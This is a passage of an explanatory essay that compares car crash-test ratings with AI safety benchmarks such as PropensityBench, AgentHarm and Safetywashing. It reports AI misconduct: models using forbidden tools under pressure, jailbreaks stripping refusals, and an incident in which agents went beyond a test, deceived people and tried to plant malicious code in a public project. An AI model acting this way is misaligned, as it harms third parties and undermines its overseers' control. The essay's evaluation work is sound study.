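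Cars with the same star rating can have opposite weaknesses. In a late round of tests described by Euro NCAP (2025), the Alpine A390 earned four stars with only 74 per cent for adult protection. The Kia PV5 and Toyota Aygo X also earned four, but lost points because of their crash avoidance systems. The Alpine's weakness matters more to someone who mostly fears being hit by other drivers, while the weakness of the other two matters more to someone worried about falling asleep at the wheel.

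A high stage score can also include a poor result, because the score is a sum. The Geely E2 lost considerable points because it didn't adequately protect the driver's legs in a frontal crash. It still earned five stars, since the cap for red results doesn't cover occupants' legs. The Kia Seltos earned five stars with just 5 per cent of the points for protecting a pedestrian's pelvis, according to TecnoAndroid. It presumably avoided the cap because at least one test point wasn't red.

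The new scheme has weaker minimum requirements for pedestrian protection. Van Ratingen's limits for 2012 required 60 per cent in the pedestrian impact tests alone. Since 2026 those tests have been part of Crash Protection, with no minimum of their own beyond the cap and the rule about braking points. A car with 75 of the 80 points for occupants and 10 of the 20 for pedestrians and cyclists scores 85, well above the limit for five stars. A government that cares about everyone on the road might prefer the old arrangement, although the new one rewards braking that may prevent the car from hitting a pedestrian.

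Even with the worst-score rule, Euro NCAP has to judge how important each stage is, because the limits it sets act as weights. For example, 35 of the 100 points for Post-Crash Safety are for rescue sheets, which show firefighters where to cut and where the battery is. A car without them can score at most 65 in that stage, and points from other stages can't make up the difference, so it earns no more than three stars. Car F is held to the same rating by a Crash Protection score of 62. Rescue sheets are cheap, so the rule probably works well as an incentive. But it is hard to defend as a measure of risk, and Euro NCAP's own ranking gives the whole stage a weight of only 10 per cent.

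The limits also determine where manufacturers spend their money. Of the sixteen cars, only the Leaf scored below 80 for Crash Protection with standard equipment. For the rest, a higher Crash Protection score earns no extra star unless it makes up for a shortfall in Crash Avoidance. The fastest way to keep five stars in 2027 and 2028 is to improve sensors and driver monitoring. The largest safety gains may well be there now, but nobody has yet had time to check by comparing the new star ratings with injuries on the road.

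Such a comparison will be difficult. Tingvall could compare two cars in the same crash because the stars then measured crash protection alone. The stars now also reflect how often a car is expected to crash, so researchers will probably have to test each stage separately, using injuries per crash for Crash Protection and induced exposure for Crash Avoidance.

For that reason, and because buyers face different risks, the four separate scores seem more informative than the stars. Euro NCAP publishes both, and its programme director, Aled Williams, advises buyers to begin with the stars and then look at the individual scores. This is a sensible compromise as long as people treat the stars as a minimum standard and not as a ranking. However, the law does not require carmakers to meet that standard. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, welcomed the 2026 rules but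 insists in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that voluntary ratings are no substitute for legislation. Renault, for example, could go on selling the Zoe after it received zero stars, because the car had failed a consumer test and not a legal one.

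## Harm given a failure and failures avoided in AI systems

The injury identity for cars multiplies exposure, crashes per unit of exposure and injuries per crash. AI systems need two versions of it, because they can cause harm by failing at a useful task or by succeeding at a harmful one. For accidents, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose, the identity is

harm = tasks × failures per task × harm per failure

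Misuse, in which a person asks the system to do harm, and harmful actions that nobody asked for need an extra factor:

harm = opportunities × attempts per opportunity × successes per attempt × harm per success

An opportunity is any situation in which the system could attempt something harmful, such as a request from a fraudster. The system's propensity is the number of attempts it makes per opportunity. The number of successes per attempt depends largely on its capability, meaning what it can do when it tries.

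A more capable system fails less often at useful tasks, but it also succeeds more often at harmful ones. In this invented example, two models have the same propensity and differ only in capability.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 5 | 1 |
| Harm per failure | $100 | $100 |
| **Harm from accidents** | $5 million | $1 million |
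| Opportunities for harmful action | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts per 100 opportunities | 2 | 2 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 5 | 50 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Harm from attempts** | $200,000 | $2 million |

The stronger model does less harm overall, $3 million compared with $5.2 million for the weaker one, although its harm from attempts is ten times as high. That ranking depends on how much harm each successful attempt does. If each did $100,000 of harm, the totals would be $11 million for the stronger model and $6 million for the weaker one. The totals are equal at about $44,000 per successful attempt.

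The weaker model made 200 harmful attempts, but only 10 succeeded because it lacked the capability to carry out the rest. An evaluator who counted only successes might wrongly conclude that the model seldom attempts harm. If its developer made it as capable as the stronger model and changed nothing else, 100 of the 200 attempts would succeed. To keep successes at 10, the developer would have to cut attempts from 2 per 100 opportunities to 0.2.

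Capability can also change how people use a system, much as some drivers went faster once they had practised with anti-lock brakes. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, a study of medical advice from AI, warn that doctors are more likely to accept an error from a system that is usually right. Suppose users catch half of the weaker model's 50,000 failures but only a tenth of the stronger model's 10,000. They then miss 25,000 failures from the weaker model and 9,000 from the stronger one. The failure rate has fallen by 80 per cent, but the harm from accidents has fallen by only 64 per cent.

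### Measuring attempts when success is certain

AI evaluators can isolate a single factor, as a laboratory crash test does for cars. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tools, which are functions a model can call, for dangerous actions that the models couldn't necessarily have carried out alone. The tools always worked, so every attempt succeeded, and the test measured only whether a model would make the attempt.

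The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which covers AI systems copying themselves or gathering resources without permission. In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools that are supposed to accomplish it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the model to use the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do.

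The safe tool always returns an error, and the test makes clear that the model didn't cause it. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile, it receives up to 12 messages with increasing pressure, such as a deadline or a financial loss. Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. A model's score is the share of tests in which it used the forbidden tool at any point. In another condition, they gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings.

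| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4, but under pressure it used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude did. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the scores, because when asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time.

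Sehwag and colleagues also compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that capability and propensity are largely separate. They write in their chart's caption that more capable models used the forbidden tool slightly more often, but in the main text that these models were slightly safer. This inconsistency hardly matters, because with only 12 models a correlation that small could easily be chance. But the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate link in either direction is still possible. A high rating doesn't guarantee a low propensity, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the top-rated models and had the worst score under pressure.

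The scores, which average 46.9 per cent, are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often any of them would attempt harm in ordinary use. A test can last for 156 turns, and one use of the forbidden tool at any point counts. The safe route is also permanently blocked, which is uncommon in everyday work. A model may suspect that the situation isn't real, and Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that real tools in a sealed test environment would be more realistic. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

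### Scoring how much of a harmful task gets done

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures both whether a model attempts harmful tasks and how much of them it completes. It contains 110 tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, each in four versions. A task requires the model to use two to eight simulated tools, often in a specific order. The score is the share of a checklist that the model completes, with partial credit, and a separate measure records whether it refused.

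The score is roughly the share of tasks a model doesn't refuse multiplied by the share of the checklist it completes on those tasks. In one condition, GPT-4o refused 13.6 per cent of the tasks and completed 84.2 per cent of the checklist on the rest. Multiplying 0.864 by 0.842 gives 0.727, which matches its overall score of 72.7 per cent.

Two models can therefore get the same score for different reasons, like the two invented cars with equal injury rates. A model that refuses half the tasks and completes the rest perfectly scores 50 per cent, as does a model that never refuses but completes only half of each checklist. Becoming more capable could raise the second model's score to 100 per cent but would not change the first's.

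The refusal rate helps to tell these cases apart, as does a set of harmless twin tasks, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 13.5 per cent on the harmful tasks and refused 85.2 per cent of them. With a jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing, refusals fell to 16.7 per cent and the score rose to 68.7 per cent. On the harmful tasks it no longer refused, the model completed 81.9 per cent of the checklist, almost exactly the same share as on the harmless twins. Its low score had come from refusals rather than a lack of skill, so the model lost that protection when it stopped refusing.

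The opposite happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model whose lower score was not a sign of caution. It did worse than GPT-4o partly because it made up details that its tools needed and was less able to recover from the resulting errors.

A high AgentHarm score shows that a model will go along with a harmful request and can follow the steps, but not how much damage would result, because the tools are simulated and the tasks are fairly easy. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the tasks proxies. The models they tested date from 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

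### Grading how bad an error is

Few AI safety tests measure harm per failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Of the 210, 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Most benchmarks also leave out exposure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm requests and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05 per cent of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93 per cent concerned sexual content. By the formula, the model would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 900 sexual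 ones in every 100,000 queries. Yu and colleagues' table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula. The calculation can't show which category does more harm, because one answer that encourages suicide may be worse than hundreds of sexual ones.

In medicine, Wu and colleagues graded the severity of errors in their benchmark, NOHARM, which has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, and three doctors rated each one from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

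Across 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A benchmark that tested only for dangerous statements would miss these omissions, because every sentence of the advice could be correct.

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the doctor did nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Even the worst system had a lower rate. Like a court working out an enhanced injury, an evaluator needs to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. The worst system looks useful for a patient who would otherwise get no advice, but not for one who could see a specialist the same day.

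Wu and colleagues combine errors into one score by giving mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. These weights can determine which system looks safer, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 40 | 10 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 3 |
| All errors | 41 | 13 |
| Total if a severe error counts 24 | 64 | 82 |
| Total if a severe error counts 10 | 50 | 40 |

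X looks safer only if a severe error counts more than 15 times as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. That stability isn't evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. The rate of severe errors is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the weights.

These figures also measure potential harm, and assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. In practice, a doctor might order a test that the advice left out, or might ignore good advice. In a randomised study of 101 doctors, those with AI assistance wrote better plans than those without it, but they often left out the AI's useful recommendations. Harm to patients depends on the doctor as well as the system, just as injuries in a car crash depend partly on who is wearing a seat belt.

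*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also grades severity, on a scale from no harm to death, to examine whether models are more likely to repeat a clinician's mild mistakes or the potentially fatal ones.

Grading on this scale takes a lot of expert time. AI graders could save some of it, but their reliability has varied. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges hardly agreed on absolute scores, with an agreement of 0.042 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. NOHARM's automated grader did far better, agreeing with doctors at about 0.80 on a similar scale, slightly above the doctors' agreement with one another. This is probably because it only matches the advice to actions that doctors have already rated, without having to judge how harmful they are.

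### Crashworthy code

Designers can reduce the harm each failure causes, and the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2019) argues in *Crashworthy Code* that the law should make them do so when their software controls physical things, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and medical devices. Software is so complex that nobody can guarantee it won't fail, however much a company spends on testing. A court that asks only whether the company should have prevented a failure therefore has no good way to decide what was reasonable.

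Choi draws on the rulings that made carmakers liable for injuries their designs added in a crash. He proposes that courts accept that some software failures are inevitable and look instead at whether the company limited the damage. They would examine the software's fault tolerance, its ability to keep working or stop safely after something goes wrong.

Suppose a delivery drone's navigation software freezes over a town. If a simple backup controller takes over and lowers the drone slowly, the drone may break a rotor. Without a backup, a drone weighing several kilos falls into the street. Under Choi's proposal, the company wouldn't be liable just because the software froze, but it could be liable for leaving out the backup.

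The law professor Margot Kaminski reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2019 and called it "a thoughtful way out of the impasse" between people who want companies to pay for every accident their software causes and people who want to shield companies so that they keep innovating. She admired Choi for being thorough, for not overreaching, and for finding an answer to a new problem in case law from the 1960s. Her review raises no objections, though Jotwell exists to publish reviews of work that its contributors like.

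Carmakers became liable for enhanced injuries as well as for defects that cause crashes, such as bad brakes. If courts judged software only by its fault tolerance, a company with a good backup system would have less reason to prevent easily avoidable errors. An injured person would still have to show what a better design would have changed, which was the difficulty in *Huddell*. This may be easier with software, since engineers can often rerun the same failure with a safeguard added, but less so with AI models that respond differently each time.

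Fault tolerance also works only if the backup doesn't fail in the same way as the main system. NOHARM provides some evidence of this in AI. When one model reviewed another's medical advice, the results were 2.6 percentage points better on average than when a model reviewed its own. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors. The gain is modest, and the choice of model for the final review mattered more.

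### Attempts and harm on the live internet

Choi had malfunctions in mind, and malfunctioning software doesn't look for a way round a backup controller. An AI agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps, may look for one. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some agents had done so during one of its tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure everything the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public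 software project and deceived people to have it approved, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

The attempt identity separates attempted harm from resulting harm. Agents made harmful attempts in 8 per cent of the runs, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm. An evaluator who considered only one of these facts could overlook the attempts or describe them as a disaster. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* rightly mentions in the same passage that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence of harm. The finding is still AISI's own, although it plans an outside review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

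The lack of harm is weak evidence of the agents' restraint. In Haddon's matrix, the maintainer belongs to the environment, like a lighting pole that gives way when a car hits it. With a less careful maintainer, the same attempt might have succeeded. Another person, who was suspicious of the code, opened it in a secure, isolated system. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Even if the 10 runs were independent, the absence of harm would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 26 per cent.

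The attempt rates are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), while nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent) included such actions. One agent was responsible for most of the activity, and it left messages that later agents found and used.

The conditions were also unusual. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. PropensityBench creates a similar situation deliberately, with a safe tool that never works. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

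AISI now plans tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. In July, staff stopped every run within about an hour of an alert from its general security monitoring, but the activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. The new measures should reduce opportunities, successes and the harm from each success. They wouldn't make a model less inclined to try, so that inclination would remain if a developer released the same model without such controls.

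## Whether AI safety scores measure something other than capability

A developer can raise a model's score on a safety test without making the model less inclined to do harm. Suppose a test has questions about whether popular health myths are true. A larger model has learned more facts, so it answers more questions correctly, and its developer can present the higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures which safety benchmarks allow it.

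### Comparing two rankings

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They took 26 chat models and 12 general benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one of these usually do well on the others. If each model is a point on a chart with 12 axes, one for each benchmark, the points form a long cloud that runs from weak models to strong ones. The direction in which the cloud is longest is the first principal component, and a model's position along it is its capability score:

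capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average on the first benchmark, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight, which follows from the shape of the cloud. The single number this formula gives accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

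ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation and give it as a percentage. For comparison, they note that maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent.

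| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to stop a model from refusing | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without harming others or seeking power | −49.9% |
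| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse on safety. Around half of the benchmarks in the study had high positive correlations with capability. Ren and colleagues count any correlation under 40 per cent as low, including MACHIAVELLI's −49.9 per cent, but that is a moderate negative correlation. With 26 models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −74 to −14 per cent, even if we treat the models as independent.

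ETHICS tests what a model knows about right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest this may explain the different correlations, but warn against relying on the distinction without measuring. Newer evidence shows that models do not always act on what they know. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a study of models that anyone can download, found that the models recognised a harm and still gave guidance in 79 per cent of cases about surveillance but only 4 per cent of cases about trafficking.

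Small differences in a test's design can also change what it measures. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with ambiguous context and a second set in which the context settles the answer. The ambiguous set has a capabilities correlation of −37.3 per cent. The correlation for the second set is 76.8 per cent, because that set mainly tests question answering. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the second set as a measure of safety.

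The clearest case is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one as 0, and a lower score is better. If a model is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time, its Brier score is

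0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

A second model reports 100 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 92 per cent of the time. Its Brier score of 0.08 makes it look better than the first, even though it gives no warning when an answer might be wrong. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, much as injuries per kilometre combine a car's crash rate with the protection it gives in a crash. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1 per cent.

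### What a capabilities correlation leaves open

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Scoring models by coin toss would also give a correlation close to zero.

A safety property can be important even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods probably misleads fewer people, even if only because it knows more. *Safetywashing* argues that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't. That is sensible advice, provided that the benchmark captures the property. A model might learn the right answers to every question about misconceptions and still deceive users when it has something to gain.

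Rank correlations also ignore the size of differences. If ten models scored between 70.0 and 70.9 in order of capability, the correlation would be 100 per cent, but no developer could claim much credit for a gain of 0.1. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a post that accompanied the paper, and suggested also reporting how widely scores vary.

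The correlations can also change, according to the post. TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models, and the post predicts that sycophancy will likewise become more closely tied to capability as models improve. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about models released since.

### Four tests of AI agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score. They reported results for up to 22 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four benchmarks. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.

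R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

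A related problem is that models can get almost the same F1 while treating safe records very differently, as the table below shows. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records as safe, but by the published figures it caught nearly all the unsafe ones, so its F1 was about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97 per cent of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. NHTSA avoided this kind of problem in its stability test by requiring the car to move a minimum distance sideways, so it can't pass by barely turning. For R-Judge, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results for safe and unsafe records separately.

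| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: resistance to hidden instructions | AgentHarm: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models with results on these three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge's safe records. GPT-4.1 nano was the most resistant to hidden instructions but below average on AgentHarm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) had already found no evidence of agreement among four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was 0.10, where identical rankings would give 1 and four random rankings would average 0.25.

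These benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, just as a car can do well against NHTSA's flat wall and badly in an IIHS overlap test. It would be a mistake to treat one result as a general safety ranking.

Wang and colleagues at first thought they had found a trade-off. Among seven models, those that recognised more of R-Judge's safe records as safe did worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. The figure for 18 models is also unstable, since removing one developer's models moves it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which developer is left out.

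This instability is a reason for caution about other small studies, including one in which Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety among 12 models.

### Signs of something besides capability

Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA. On R-Judge, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of safe records recognised correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. So even within one benchmark, the choice of score affects how much the result reflects capability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise concludes that, for small models, how far capability is confused with safety depends heavily on how each test suite is built.

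The best evidence that a safety score can measure something other than capability comes from AgentHarm. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test, with a correlation of 0.72. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97 when they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result suggests that AgentHarm measures that kind of compliance consistently, but not that it measures safety in general.

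Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another. We would expect this if safety training matters, although the study can't show the cause.

AgentHarm's scoring complicates this, because a harmful attempt that fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B may have ranked first partly because it couldn't complete the tasks. Lack of knowledge alone probably doesn't explain its result, since Mistral Nemo scored slightly lower on GPQA and completed far more of the harmful tasks. But GPQA doesn't test the ability to use tools, which these tasks require.

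The audit has other limits. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and got AgentDojo results for only five models. They planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat all the findings as exploratory. After adjusting for capability, they found no clear link between any of the safety scores and success at ordinary tasks, but the study was too small to detect moderate links reliably.

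### Newer models

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, several of them from 2026, on a different kind of safety. It has 400 requests for advice from fictional people whose circumstances leave them few options, such as refugees without papers. They don't say what the obstacle is, so the model has to infer it. Calling the police might be sensible for most people, but it could get a stateless person detained.

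An AI judge gave each answer marks from 1 to 5. The overall score covers qualities such as whether the model understood the situation and whether the person could act on the advice. Iranmanesh and colleagues call the second quality "Capability". The term comes from the economist Amartya Sen's theory of what people are really able to do and doesn't refer to the model's general ability. They mark the safety of the advice separately.

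| Model | Overall score | Safety of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.39 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.99 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.60 | 3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.26 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.43 | 2.04 |
| LFM2-24B | 1.84 | 1.91 |

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't follow capability, but their figures support this only for the better models. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the overall score and safety is about 0.87, as high as the correlations that worried Ren and colleagues. Among the eight models with the best overall scores, it is about 0.14. Eight models are too few to establish that the relationship disappears among the best models, but they show that a better overall score doesn't guarantee safer advice. For example, Opus 4.8 is well ahead of Sonnet 4.6 overall but slightly behind it on safety.

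The study also reports that the gap between how caring an answer sounds and how safe it is grows with the overall score (correlation 0.96). The gap would tend to grow anyway, because tone seems to count towards the overall score and varies much more between models than safety does.

All the requests are in English, and residents of the regions concerned have checked only half of them. The AI judge's marks closely matched those of human graders on a sample. But the same judge produced both the overall and the safety marks, so any general bias toward certain answers could make the two look more closely related than they are.

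*FORTIS* (2026), which tests whether agents use more access than a task needs, reports a similar result. In its comparisons of models from the same family, no larger model does better than the smaller one on every measure, and one does worse on all of them.

### Physics and reworded prompts

The comparison with cars has so far suggested that evaluators should measure each factor separately. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) objects that AI benchmarks, unlike crash tests, lack a theory of why their results should hold in other conditions. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand the same crash at lower speeds, because they know how speed and structure affect the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a prompt determine whether a model refuses it.

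Researchers gave 11 models 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with each request in 20 slightly different versions. The harmful content stayed the same, but the surrounding instructions or details such as capitalization changed. For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the highest- and lowest-scoring versions. For Mixtral 8x7B, the difference was 20 points.

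These results show that testing with a single wording isn't enough, but they don't support the paper's broader claim that benchmark scores give no information about performance in use. In a typical model, only about a quarter of the pairs of wordings differed significantly. A range of 5 points is also much too small to hide the difference between a model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and one that refuses 60 per cent. The models were mostly small, and stronger ones may be more consistent or less so.

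Evaluators can respond by testing many wordings and reporting the worst result as well as the average, but they would still miss wordings that nobody thought of. According to Yu and colleagues, 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test only known risks with predetermined triggers, which also makes it easier for developers to design to the test.

Physics gives crash tests less of a guarantee than Stanovsky and colleagues imply. It supports predictions about the same crash at a lower speed, but not about a crash of a different shape. Some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side for the small overlap test, and IIHS discovered this by crashing the passenger side rather than by calculation. Confidence in crash tests also rests on road data, such as Kahane's finding that belted drivers died less often in cars with better scores. AI evaluators could similarly check whether models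 with better scores cause fewer incidents per million uses. They wouldn't need a theory of how models work, but developers would have to share data on both use and incidents.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators stop relying on benchmarks and instead require human oversight in high-risk uses, with audits of what systems do in practice. Like road statistics, such audits would catch problems that test designers did not anticipate, but people may get hurt before the problems appear in the data.

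### When capability makes the crash worse

Another difference concerns severity. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) offers crash tests as a model for evaluating AI, and describes researchers sending a car into a barrier by remote control. The researchers choose the speed, so a powerful engine doesn't make the crash any faster.

With AI, the harm from each attempt may depend on the capability of the model that makes it. Here is an invented example.

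| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per 1,000 opportunities | 4 | 1 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 20% | 60% |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm per 1,000 opportunities | $8,000 | $30,000 |

The newer model attempts harm only a quarter as often, but it does almost four times as much damage. A propensity test would show an improvement because it counts only the attempts.

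Some evidence suggests that capability and potential harm grow together. *Safetywashing* reports correlations of −81 to −87.5 per cent between capabilities and safety scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Yu and colleagues make the same point with GPT-2, an early model that couldn't have helped anyone design a weapon even if it never refused a request. But knowledge of dangerous subjects isn't harm, and nobody has measured how damage per successful attempt rises with capability.

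Evaluators can hold severity fixed, as crash-test engineers do. PropensityBench similarly holds success fixed by giving models harmful tools that always work. Evaluators can then measure separately how much a model could achieve with its safeguards off, and multiply the results. This works only if each factor stays the same when the others change. A model might attempt something more often when it is likely to succeed, whereas a car doesn't become more likely to crash because its engineers expect it to survive. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) reports that models which produced better work also carried out more of the harmful actions that attackers tried to induce. The attack success rate combines willingness with ability, so it doesn't show whether those models were more willing, more able, or both.

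A car's mass is a closer parallel to capability than its engine is. A heavy car does more damage to a lighter one whatever its star rating, and NHTSA limits comparisons of frontal ratings to vehicles of the same class and similar weight. Evaluators could similarly compare safety scores only between models of similar capability, or compare the same model before and after safety training. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions would last, because researchers have abandoned them before when a benchmark became popular. Capability also has no unit as simple as the pound. And a fair comparison between two very capable models wouldn't show whether either is safe enough to release.

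### The model and the system around it

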